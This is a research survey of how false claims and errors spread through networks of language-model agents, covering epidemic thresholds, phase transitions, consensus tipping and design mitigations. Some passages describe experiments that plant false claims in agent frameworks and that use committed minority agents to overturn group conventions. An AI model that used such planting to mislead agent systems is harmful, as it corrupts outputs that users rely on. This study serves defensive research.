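Suppose an agent in the bus project reads messages from two colleagues who both believe that the depot can charge 20 buses. If β is 0.1, the agent resists each colleague with probability 0.9 and both with probability 0.81, so it adopts the false limit with probability 0.19. If each colleague holds the false belief with probability one half, the chance of adoption is 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. The general rule is

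*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − Π(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

where the product Π runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term covers the case in which the agent already held the false statement and kept it. The second covers the case in which it did not hold the statement and picked it up.

While the error is still rare, almost every agent is free of it, and two colleagues seldom convert the same agent in the same round. The rule then simplifies to

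*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + β Σ *s*ⱼ(*t*)

Written for all agents at once, this is **s**(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*]**s**(*t*). Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *A* has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. If errors can circulate through the whole graph, their long-run growth factor per round is 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), where ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of *A*. The error grows if this factor exceeds 1, which means

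βρ(*A*) > δ.

Epidemiologists usually write the same condition as β/δ > 1/ρ(*A*), a form that *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) credits to Chakrabarti and colleagues.

### Six agents in three graphs

To find the spectral radius ρ by hand, we choose a positive weight for each agent so that the total it receives from its neighbours is the same multiple of its own weight for every agent. That multiple is ρ. In a two-way cycle, where each agent exchanges messages with two neighbours, we can give every agent weight 1. Each agent then receives 1 + 1, so ρ is 2. In a fully connected group of six with the same weights, each agent receives 5, so ρ is 5.

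In a star, the hub needs a larger weight than the specialists. If its weight is √5 and each of the five specialists has weight 1, the hub receives 5 and each specialist receives √5. Every agent receives √5 times its own weight, so the spectral radius is √5, or about 2.24. The star has fewer links than the cycle (10 versus 12) but a higher spectral radius, because the hub sends whatever it picks up from one specialist to all of them.

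With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, only the fully connected group crosses the threshold:

| Six agents | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*), compared with δ = 0.3 | Growth factor per round | β above which the error grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way cycle | 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Fully connected | 5 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.06 |

Even there, the error doesn't spread to every agent. As more agents adopt it, fewer are left to do so, and under the full rule the share of agents with the error levels off at about 36%, where new adoptions balance recoveries. An error can therefore "take over" in the theory's sense while most agents are free of it at any given time.

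The equations also describe averages, and a single run can go differently. If one agent in the fully connected group holds the false limit, the chance that it drops the limit in the next round is 0.3, and the chance that none of the other five adopts it is 0.9⁵, so the error has an 18% chance of disappearing after one round. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) explains that 1/ρ(*A*) is only a lower bound on the threshold of the exact random process, and that every infection on a finite network eventually dies out. Within the model, a graph below the threshold is safe in the long run, but an outbreak on a graph above it may or may not last.

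### Why a one-way chain escapes the condition

In a one-way chain, each multiplication by *A* moves the error to the next agent. After six multiplications the result is zero, so every eigenvalue of *A* is 0 and so is the spectral radius ρ(*A*). The condition βρ(*A*) > δ therefore fails for every β, even if each agent accepts everything it reads.

Suppose each agent in the bus chain adopts the false limit from its predecessor with probability 0.9 and drops it with probability 0.05 per round. If the planner starts with the false limit, the error has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing straight down to the editor in five hops. The full update rule gives coverage of about 85% after five rounds, but the growth condition classes this chain as safe.

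The condition correctly predicts that the false limit will eventually disappear. The planner will drop it at some point, and since no agent sends messages back up the chain, it can't return there. The agents further down will then drop it one after another. But the editor hands in the report after five hops, long before that happens.

Researchers who study directed networks know that eigenvalues can be a poor guide to a short run. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) describes systems that strongly amplify a small disturbance for a while even though their eigenvalues indicate stability. According to *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024), an infection can sustain itself only if the network has a group of members who can all reach each other along the links. Without such a group, the infection can still reach most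 of the network before it disappears. Parks and Alharthi's chain is another example, since it had the smallest spectral radius but the largest total error.

For a run with a fixed number of steps, one can instead add up an error's effects along every route through the agents. Yu and colleagues do this in a model called REPA, which uses their loop-free graph of agent calls. They measure how much each agent's output changes when its input changes, multiply these responses along each route, and add the results. If the first agent on a route passes on 80% of a disturbance and the second passes on 50% of what it receives, the route contributes 40%. A second route that contributes 10% brings the total to 50%. In matrix form, the sum is *I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ, where *W* holds the measured responses and *L* is the length of the longest route. Because the sum is finite, it needs no stability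 condition and works for chains as well as loops.

REPA ranked experimental conditions well by how strongly they responded to a planted error. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement averaged 0.84 across three Qwen models, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final output directly from the initial disturbance. REPA predicted the size of the response less well. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. A developer would also need about 100 paired measurements per agent, and the result describes how much the content changes, not the probability that the task fails.

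### What do the fitted numbers look like?

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from their codeword experiment.

| Five agents | Fitted β | Fitted δ | ρ(*A*) | Coverage after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with reverse links | 0.85 | 0.020 | at least 1 with any reverse link | 82% |

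The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but each fit adjusts two parameters to only four points. The model also starts every agent at the same probability, the average coverage after the first round, so it ignores where the codeword entered.

The bigger problem is that δ is almost zero. Any graph of this kind that contains a loop has a spectral radius of at least 1, which is far above the threshold with β at 0.37 or more and δ at 0.025 or less. The condition therefore can't be used to distinguish risky graphs with loops from safe ones. It classes only graphs without loops as safe, and these include the one-way chain, where 92% of agents ended up repeating the codeword.

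The experiment's design probably pushed δ towards zero. Agents had no reason to drop a random codeword, and once all five had repeated it, the researchers counted them all as infected for the rest of the run, which ruled out any later recovery.

The fitted β is also hard to interpret. It was 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the fully connected group, but it should be about the same in every graph if it measures how readily these agents adopt a statement. Perhaps an agent that reads four messages pays less attention to each than an agent that reads one. Whatever the reason, a developer can't use a β measured in one topology to predict how errors will spread in another.

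Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of attacks in which they planted false claims in the six frameworks. The fitted β differed even between frameworks with the same topology: 0.22 and 0.47 for the two stars, and 0.59 and 0.99 for the two chains. The mean squared error was 0.029, so the model was typically off by about 17 percentage points. CrewAI, one of the stars, had a βρ(*A*) about 19 times its δ, yet the false claim reached the final output in only 42% of runs.

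Two further systems stayed above the threshold, but errors didn't take over during the run once the researchers added a layer that checked messages before delivery. Final coverage fell from 80% to between 4% and 18% in a LangGraph star, and from 76% to between 8% and 17% in an AutoGen group. The fitted δ was exactly zero with this layer, so βρ(*A*) was still larger than δ in every case, but the errors grew too slowly to spread widely before the run ended. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic and say that it isn't a calibrated predictor of risk.

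Other proposed thresholds have similar difficulties. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured how three agents that judged each other's work passed on preferences for a style of reasoning. The matrix describing this transmission has its diagonal fixed at 1, which in effect assumes that agents never lose a preference by themselves. The matrix's spectral radius therefore can't fall below 1, and any mutual influence between agents pushes it above 1. Liu acknowledges this and suggests looking at how far the spectral radius exceeds 1.

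*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, which answered factual questions over five rounds while an adversary tried to mislead them. The paper's reproduction number is meant to estimate how many further false claims each false claim produces, so errors should fade when it is below 1 and spread when it is above 1. It was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 in a fully connected group and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected agents. Yet the rate of false claims in the ring rose by 18% between the first round and the last.

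Jamshidi's equation allows for this because it adds new errors in every round. If 86% of existing errors carry over and the agents add the same number of new ones each round, the total climbs towards 1/0.14, or about seven, times the number added per round. A value below 1 means that existing errors would fade if no new ones were added, but the total can still rise while agents keep adding them.

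Jamshidi's figures also suggest that agents are less receptive to each message when they read more messages. In the ring, where each agent reads two others, the average influence per link was about 0.43. In the fully connected group, where each agent reads five, it was about 0.23. If the influence per link had stayed at 0.43, the fully connected group's reproduction number would have been 2.15.

### Can a graph have too few links and too many?

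Niu and colleagues combine a model of how errors spread with a requirement that agents have enough links to answer accurately. Without that requirement, links would only spread errors, and the safest design would have no links.

Their model follows one false claim through four states. An agent may not have received the claim, may have received it without repeating it, may assert it, or may have rejected it on the basis of evidence it still has. An agent that loses this evidence becomes vulnerable again. If all agents and links behave alike, the reproduction number is

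*R* = *q*τρ(*A*)

where τ is the average number of times an agent exposes one neighbour to the claim before it corrects itself. The factor *q* is the probability that such an exposure makes the neighbour assert the claim. With τ = 0.12 and *q* = 1/3, an agent with 16 neighbours produces 16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64 new believers on average, so the claim tends to die out. Checking facts in advance or rejecting a claim on arrival lowers *q*, while faster correction after adoption lowers τ.

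An agent needs a minimum number of links to reach a given accuracy. If each opinion is right 65% of the time, 90% accuracy takes 17 votes, the agent's own and those of 16 neighbours.

These two requirements can conflict. In a graph with two-way links, the spectral radius is at least the average number of neighbours per agent. If every agent needs at least *k* neighbours, *R* is therefore at least *q*τ*k*. When *q*τ*k* is 1 or more, no arrangement of links can be both accurate and safe. Otherwise, the safest choice is a connected graph in which every agent has exactly *k* neighbours, if one exists, because extra links or a hub would raise the spectral radius.

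Niu and colleagues work this out for 32 agents with τ = 0.12:

| Chance that an exposure leads to adoption (*q*) | *R* with 16 neighbours each | *R* when fully connected | Numbers of neighbours that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | none |

The last column assumes that every agent has the same number of neighbours. With 16 neighbours, the two requirements can't both be met once *q* reaches about 0.52. If agents are more credulous than that, no rewiring will be enough, and the developer has to improve the agents or their checks.

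The lower limit of 16 assumes independent opinions, but models often make the same mistakes. In the model of correlated votes from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, agents with 65% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 would never exceed about 71% accuracy together, however many of them voted, so no graph could reach the 90% target.

The two halves of the theory also assume different behaviour. One mistaken neighbour among 16 has little influence on an agent's vote, but in the model of spread, each exposure to that neighbour has a fixed chance of converting the agent, regardless of what the other 15 say. Agents that followed the majority would resist an isolated error much better than the spread model assumes, but they would also be more likely to adopt it once most of their neighbours were wrong. Niu and colleagues keep the two calculations separate, and their simulations of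 spread don't include the vote.

### When does density stop mattering?

The upper limit on links exists because each new link adds exposure. The limit disappears if every agent divides a fixed total influence *b* equally among the agents it writes to. The reproduction number is then *qb* for every topology in which each agent writes to at least one other agent.

A two-way cycle and a star show why. In the cycle, each agent gives half of its influence to each neighbour, so each agent receives ½ + ½ = 1 share. In the star, the hub gives a fifth of its influence to each of five specialists, and each specialist gives all of its influence to the hub. An error that goes from the hub to the specialists and back is therefore multiplied by 5 × 1/5 × 1 = 1. The matrix of shares has a spectral radius of 1 in both graphs, so *R* depends only on *q* and *b*. With *b* = 1.8 and *q* = 1/3, for example,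 *R* is 0.6 whether agents have two neighbours or thirty.

This result has precedents in the study of disease. *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (2009) covers both infected individuals who contact one neighbour at a time and those who contact all of them. *The influence of the network topology on epidemic spreading* (2011) gives the largest eigenvalue as 1 for any network in the first case, while in the second it depends on the network's links.

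Real agents may fall between the two cases. Xie and colleagues' β was 0.92 in the chain and had a fitted value of 0.37 per link in the fully connected group. The value per link would have been 0.23 if each sender had to divide a fixed total of 0.92 among four readers, and 0.92 if β didn't depend on the number of links. The agents sent their full messages to everyone, so any dilution more likely occurred in the readers' attention than in what the senders wrote. That mechanism differs from the one in the theorem, but it would also weaken the effect of density.

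### What did the simulations and the grok-4.3 test check?

Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations of 32 agents, with 500 simulations for each combination of link density, *q* and rule for dividing influence. Each agent was a state that changed at random, with no language model. The researchers counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents asserted the claim at some point.

With a fixed exposure per link and *q* = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when agents had 16 neighbours (*R* = 0.64) and in 19.6% when they had 30 (*R* = 1.2). With *q* = 2/3, the share rose from 26.6% to 58.4%. Outbreaks became more common as *R* increased, but there was no sharp jump at *R* = 1. Some occurred well below that threshold, and four out of five claims failed to spread widely at *R* = 1.2. In a group this small, chance makes the threshold less sharp than the equations predict.

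Density still affected the outcome when each sender's total influence was fixed. With *q* = 2/3, *R* was 1.2 at every density, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. The theorem covers whether a rare error tends to multiply, but not how far it eventually spreads.

The experiment with grok-4.3 tested how a false claim spreads but not how readily the model believes one by default, because the model always followed the reliabilities displayed in its prompt. Two of the six agents therefore adopted the false claim whenever they saw it, and the other four never did. The researchers rotated the private sources evenly among the agents over 36 invented questions, so on average a third of the neighbours would adopt the claim. Anyone who knew that the model would follow the displayed reliabilities could have calculated in advance the average number of agents that would adopt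 it.

In 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other agents in the cycle and 33% in both denser graphs. In the cycle, an agent that rejected the claim could keep it from reaching a more credulous one. In the denser graphs, the claim reached both credulous agents and then stopped because no other agent would accept it.

Each agent answered only once, so no agent could drop the claim and adopt it again. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether an error keeps itself going above the threshold.

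### Thresholds for agents that follow the majority

An older theory makes the opposite assumption about how agents combine messages. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts how John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a computer built from unreliable parts could still calculate reliably if each part's error rate stayed below a critical value, though the circuit had to be deeper. His method used gates that take three inputs and output the majority value.

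Suppose agents work in layers on a yes-or-no question. Each agent reads three agents from the layer before, takes the majority answer, and then reverses it by mistake with probability ε. If a share *x* of one layer is wrong and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³. The wrong share in the next layer is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

With ε = 5%, the wrong share settles at about 6%, no matter how many layers follow. With ε = 15%, it settles at 31%. With ε = 20%, it drifts to 50%, and the last layer is no better than a coin toss. Near an even split, the majority rule multiplies any lead by 1.5 and the mistakes multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The lead therefore lasts only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which puts the critical value of ε at 1/6.

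A chain in which each agent reads only one other has no such protection. With ε = 5%, the answer is wrong 44% of the time after 20 hops, and at any error rate above zero, a long enough chain loses the correct answer completely.

The layered graph has no loops, so its spectral radius is 0, like the one-way chain's. It still has a threshold, which the epidemic condition doesn't capture. *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (2018) finds the same critical value of 1/6 for randomly connected layers when the mistakes occur on the links instead of in the agents. The layers also have to be wide enough. In the results of *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018), layer width grows with the logarithm of the depth.

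Extra links can make a network of logic gates more tolerant of errors. According to *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026), gates with *k* inputs can't compute reliably above an error rate of 1/2 − 1/(2√*k*), which is 28% for five inputs and 38% for seventeen. More inputs help because the correct ones can outvote a wrong one, whereas in the epidemic model each additional message is another chance to be misled. Whether extra links help or harm therefore depends on how agents weigh conflicting messages, which the graph doesn't show.

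Von Neumann's approach also requires several agents to carry the same information, but many agent systems divide the work instead. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analyses trees in which each branch gathers different findings and passes them up. If an agent that reads *b* findings keeps each with probability 1/*b*, a tree of any size and shape delivers one finding on average. For example, an average of one finding in nine survives whether a single agent reads all nine or three agents read three each and pass what they keep to a fourth.

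Real agents do better than this. In records of research agents, an agent that received ten search results carried about 3.5 of them into its next message. But an agent that received only one result carried it forward 57% of the time, partly because some results were of no use. Adding branches brings in more findings, but doesn't make any particular finding more likely to be carried forward.

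## Have abrupt transitions been observed in real models?

In the previous section's theories, a small change in one number can determine whether an error dies out or keeps spreading. Physicists call this a phase transition if the whole system's behaviour switches at a critical value and the switch gets sharper as the system grows. Several papers describe groups of language models, and single agents, in these terms.

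### What would count as a transition?

A convincing experiment would vary one setting in small steps and show that the jump gets sharper in larger systems and occurs where a theory had predicted.

Testing chain lengths in small increments matters because widely spaced lengths can make a gradual decline look abrupt. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the overall success rate, *p*ⁿ, never drops by more than ten points from one step to the next. A researcher who tested only lengths of 1, 20 and 40 would record 90%, 12% and 1%, and might conclude that the model collapses somewhere before step 20.

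An S-shaped curve can be even more misleading. The formula 1/(1 + e^((*n* − 14)/2)) gives these success rates:

| *n* | 5 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 99% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 5% | 0% |

If success is plotted only at 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, it drops from 88% at 10 steps to 5% at 20. Plotting every step shows that the decline is spread over those ten steps, with success falling by at most about 12 percentage points in a single step.

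Majority voting shows how a transition can sharpen as the number of agents grows. Suppose each agent's accuracy on yes-or-no questions rises from 45% to 55%. The accuracy of a majority vote among 5 independent agents then rises from 41% to 59%. With 101 agents it rises from 16% to 84%, and with 1,001 from 0.1% to 99.9%. We can predict from theory that the jump occurs around an individual accuracy of 50%.

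But these voters never communicate. A group can seem to switch together just because each member's own tendency has changed, so an experiment also has to show that the agents influence one another.

### One agent that loses track

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested how well a single agent keeps track of a changing situation. In their main puzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. They varied the number of things to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of conditions on each subgoal (1, 2, 4 or 6), with 100 runs per combination. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more.

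They defined a cliff as a drop of more than 30 points between neighbouring settings. Each size on the grid is twice the one before, so the smooth S-shaped curve above would easily meet that definition. They had also chosen this puzzle partly because success fell by at least 20 points between neighbouring settings in a pilot, which made a steep result more likely.

A finer scan put the critical size at about 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. No theory had predicted these values. The paper concludes that stronger models have larger critical sizes, but GPT-4o's was smaller than GPT-4o mini's.

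In 71% to 78% of the failed runs near the boundary, the agent's record of the situation went wrong before its first invalid action, usually two steps earlier. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the main puzzle, the record was 84% accurate three steps before that action, then 68%, 51% and finally 39%. A developer could use this drop in accuracy as a warning, but it doesn't show an abrupt transition, because slowly accumulating errors could produce the same order of events. Song and Cai report a steep decline whose position depends on the model, but they don't claim it is a phase transition in the physicists' strict sense.

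### Does a chain suppress what a full network amplifies?

Liu's *Contagion Networks*, which has a threshold that any mutual influence exceeds, also reports a switch between two topologies. The three DeepSeek agents adjusted how often they used five reasoning strategies after each judgment, and Liu measured influence by the size of that adjustment. In a chain, the product of the influence across three successive hops averaged 0.0126 over four runs, which Liu interprets as suppression. In a fully connected group, the agents' choices became slightly more concentrated, which Liu interprets as a cascade.

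These are different measurements, so comparing them can't show that the two topologies behave differently. Multiplying three numbers of around 0.2 gives a small result. Liu's figures for pairs of agents give about 0.005 for a three-hop route through the fully connected group, which is even lower than in the chain.

Liu measured concentration by entropy, which is highest when an agent uses all five strategies equally. The agents started at the maximum, so entropy could only fall, and it fell by 0.9% to 1.6%. In a separate test without a loop, where a single agent judged another, entropy ended 2% below the maximum.

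When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the average influence was 0.134, compared with 0.202 for real judges. In a second comparison, coin flips produced the higher value, 0.169 against 0.149. The rule for adjusting strategies therefore produces much of the apparent influence by itself. The study presents a model with a threshold, but it used only three agents and varied no setting gradually, so it provides no evidence of a transition.

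### How many teammates does a search need?

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, derived a critical value before they tested it. Their agents look for a hidden combination, such as the settings that make a program fail. In each round, every surviving candidate branches into *b* longer ones, and the agents test some of them and discard those that fail. Each agent also receives test results from *d* others. If one reported result rules out a given wrong candidate with probability *q*, the number of wrong candidates changes each round by a factor of about

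*b*(1 − *q*)ᵈ.

With *b* = 2 and *q* = 0.1, the factor is 1.06 if each agent hears from six others, so wrong candidates accumulate. If each hears from seven, the factor falls to 0.96 and wrong candidates die out. More links help here because the messages contain the results of real tests.

The critical number of links depends on the task. Password guessing has no critical number, because a wrong guess gives no information about the others. If each test must wait for the previous one, communication can't shorten the search. Communication helps most when the same part appears in many candidates, because ruling out that part eliminates all of those candidates. For such tasks, the critical number is roughly 2*P* ln(*b*)/*T*, where *P* is the number of possible parts and *T* is the number in the answer. With 16 possible parts, 4 in the answer and *b* = 2, this gives 5.5, close to the paper's prediction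 of 6.1.

Zheng and colleagues ran teams of 40 agents on three tasks of this kind: solving an abstract puzzle, working with a program that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and finding the terms of an equation of motion. Agents that followed fixed rules matched the theory closely, although their critical number on the equation task was on average 17% higher than predicted.

The table shows the critical numbers for language models. In each cell, the first figure is for teams whose software shared every result automatically. The second is for teams whose agents were instructed to help the team and chose what to report.

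| Model | Puzzle (predicted: 6.1) | Aircraft program (predicted: 10.9) | Equation (predicted: 6.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6 / 12.8 | 12.8 / 17.7 | 8.8 / 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 / 16.0 | 12.9 / 29.2 | 8.3 / 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 / 7.9 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 11.0 / 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.9 / 7.1 | 10.1 / 13.7 | 8.2 / 8.5 |

The Qwen models did much worse when they could choose what to report. Qwen3.5-9B reported only 36% of its negative results, which eliminate wrong candidates, while GPT-6 Luna reported 84%.

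More reasoning generally raised the critical number for GPT-6 Luna. At higher reasoning settings, its agents converged on the same promising tests, and the number of different parts they tried on the aircraft task fell from 25.5 to 11.3. Yet individual agents were at least as likely to finish the search, so a higher critical number doesn't necessarily mean a worse result.

The measured values are less precise than they look because Zheng and colleagues tested only 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 neighbours and drew straight lines between the results. A critical number of 6.9 is thus an estimate based on teams that didn't communicate and teams in which each agent had eight neighbours.

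In a separate test with 80 agents on the puzzle, the rise in success became sharper as the answer grew from three parts to eight, but it remained smooth. The researchers did only eight runs at each number of neighbours, and they varied the length of the search rather than the size of the team. The theory predicts the number of links at which rule-following agents start to gain control of the search. In the experiments, language models crossed over gradually, often at a higher number of links than predicted.

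### Is there a largest group that can agree?

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups that had to agree on one of two meaningless labels. One agent at a time saw everyone else's current choice and chose again. For most models, the chance of choosing the first label followed

½[1 + tanh(*Fm*)],

where *m* is the first label's lead, the share of agents that support it minus the share that don't. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and *F*, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority.

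If 30 of 50 agents support the first label, its lead is 0.2. The expected lead among new answers is 0.10 when *F* = 0.5, so the majority shrinks, and 0.38 when *F* = 2, so it grows. The critical value is *F* = 1, as in a standard physical model of a magnet in which every particle affects every other.

Full agreement requires a larger *F*. An agent in a unanimous group still switches with a probability of about e^(−2*F*), so *N* agents produce less than one dissenter on average only if *F* is above ½ ln(*N*). This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, *F* also fell as groups grew. It dropped below the threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *F* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

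The time groups took to agree fits these estimates. It rose steeply near the predicted size for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, but only slowly for GPT-4 Turbo. The figure for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. This is the closest match between a calculated limit and the behaviour of live models. However, the limit concerns unanimity, so a group above it can still mostly agree. The limit is also a crossover whose position moves with group size. The model does have a true transition at *F* = 1, but changing the group size also changes *F*, so the experiment can't show whether that transition gets sharper in larger groups.

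*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) came closer to a full test. Each agent on a square grid saw its four neighbours' "yes" or "no" answers and chose its own. De Nobili tested three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B), varying the sampling temperature from 0.05 to about 3.2. The grids ranged from 10 × 10 to 24 × 24 agents, or up to 35 × 35 for one model.

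For each model, fluctuations in the group's overall opinion peaked at some temperature, and the peak was higher on larger grids. In the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet whose particles respond to their nearest neighbours, the peak grows as the grid's width to the power 1.75. The measured exponents were 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral.

Phi-4-mini's agents barely responded to their neighbours, although their results seem to match the theory perfectly. De Nobili used the record of every answer to separate the neighbours' influence from the model's own preference for one word. At low temperatures, the agents agreed because they all preferred the same word, and that preference faded as the temperature rose, so they resembled the 1,001 independent voters more than a magnet. The other two models' own preferences also outweighed their neighbours' influence, and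 De Nobili concludes that all three models show crossovers rather than genuine transitions.

The choice of words may have contributed to this result. De Marzo and colleagues found a preference for "yes" that was too strong to remove by swapping the labels at random, so they used meaningless letters instead. We therefore can't tell from De Nobili's experiment whether agents with neutral labels would show a transition.

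In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Ising model to predict how agents' opinions change. They ran about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, on mathematics questions and political statements, using four small models including GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-9B. Some links between agents were friendly and others unfriendly. The fitted model predicted opinions on new questions and in new networks better than the standard alternatives.

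The fitted values in El and colleagues' model put the groups on the ordered side of a critical "social temperature", which would explain why agents became more committed as they talked. But El and colleagues didn't move any group across that critical point, so they haven't yet observed the transition their model predicts.

### Can a small minority tip the group?

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), randomly paired agents each chose one of two letters. Agents gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't, and they remembered their last few exchanges. Once the whole group had settled on one letter, the researchers introduced agents that always chose the other, and counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent exchanges were matches again.

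Small minorities of committed agents overturned conventions in some groups, but the share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B, depending on the model and the letter used as the convention. Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned their weaker letter even without any committed agents.

For people, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a model of the same game with a critical share of about 25%, in line with experiments. The critical share varies too widely among language models for that figure to apply to all of them.

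These results show tipping in live models, but not whether it gets sharper as groups grow. Most groups had 24 agents, so each committed agent raised the committed share by about four percentage points. Llama 3 70B played in groups of 48, where one agent is about 2% of the group.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents playing a similar game with pairs of words. Each agent used a table of how likely a model was to choose each word after any sequence of recent exchanges, rather than calling the model every time. The tables came from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) and covered Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Simulations using these tables had closely reproduced the results of running the models directly.

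With 10,000 agents, Passaro and colleagues measured, to within one percentage point, the share of committed agents that overturned a convention in half of the runs. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median share was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had few neighbours.

The effect of topology also depended on the model. Overturning the convention that a Phi-4 population preferred took a median of 29% in a fully connected network, but only 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama, the sparser network was harder to tip, at 31% compared with 24% in the fully connected one. The researchers searched for these shares only at 10,000 agents, so it remains unclear here too whether the transition sharpens as the population grows.

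Another result in the same paper did become more consistent as the number of agents grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he" in a fully connected network, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with larger populations. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Chance had less effect in larger populations, as a transition would require, but the paper doesn't report the number of neighbours at which the winner changes from "he" to "she".

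The speed of agreement increased gradually with the number of neighbours per agent. Populations of QwQ-32B agents with four neighbours each took up to 12.2 times as long to agree as fully connected populations. With 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 1.05 times.

The largest effect of topology was among Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old". They never agreed in a fully connected network and always agreed when each had four fixed neighbours, at every size from 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The agreement disappeared when the simulation reshuffled everyone's neighbours before each exchange, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly. The fully connected and four-neighbour networks differ by thousands of links per agent, so comparing them doesn't show how abruptly agreement would break down if a developer added links a few at a time.

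## Which design choices lower the risk, and what do they cost?

No experiment has yet found a number of agents or links below which a system is safe. Developers can instead try to lower the risk by using fewer stages, checking work between them, and protecting the agents that most information passes through. Most of these measures use extra tokens and time, and some can make failures more likely.

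### Does the job need several stages?

The simplest way to avoid losing information at a handoff is to remove the handoff. Bu and colleagues tested a strict three-stage pipeline (understand, solve, answer) and a single call on the same 120 school word problems as the strict four-stage pipeline described earlier.

| Model | Single call | Three stages | Four stages | Three stages with a planted error | Four stages with a planted error |
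|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 85% | 57% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 84% | 69% | 3% | 20% |
| Phi-4 | 78% | 81% | 83% | 16% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 47% | 20% | 11% | 13% |

When no error was planted, one call clearly beat four stages for three of the four models. Three stages did about as well as one call. The three-stage and four-stage pipelines divide the work differently, so the number of stages may not fully explain the difference.

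The shorter pipeline handled the planted error worse, though. Removing a stage leaves one fewer place to lose information, but it doesn't help the remaining stages detect errors. With the error planted, re-grounding both later stages of the three-stage pipeline raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 12% to 55%.

A single agent can solve these problems. Kim and colleagues' results also favour a single agent for sequential planning, but not for financial analysis.

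### What does a check between stages gain?

Suppose a job does need ten stages, each with a 5% chance of an error that ruins the result. Without checks, it succeeds 60% of the time. A check after each stage lowers the error rate that reaches the next one:

| What each check does | Errors left per stage | Success over ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5% | 60% |
| Repairs 40% of errors | 3% | 74% |
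| Repairs 80% of errors | 1% | 90% |
| Repairs 80% of errors but spoils 2% of correct results | 2.9% | 75% |

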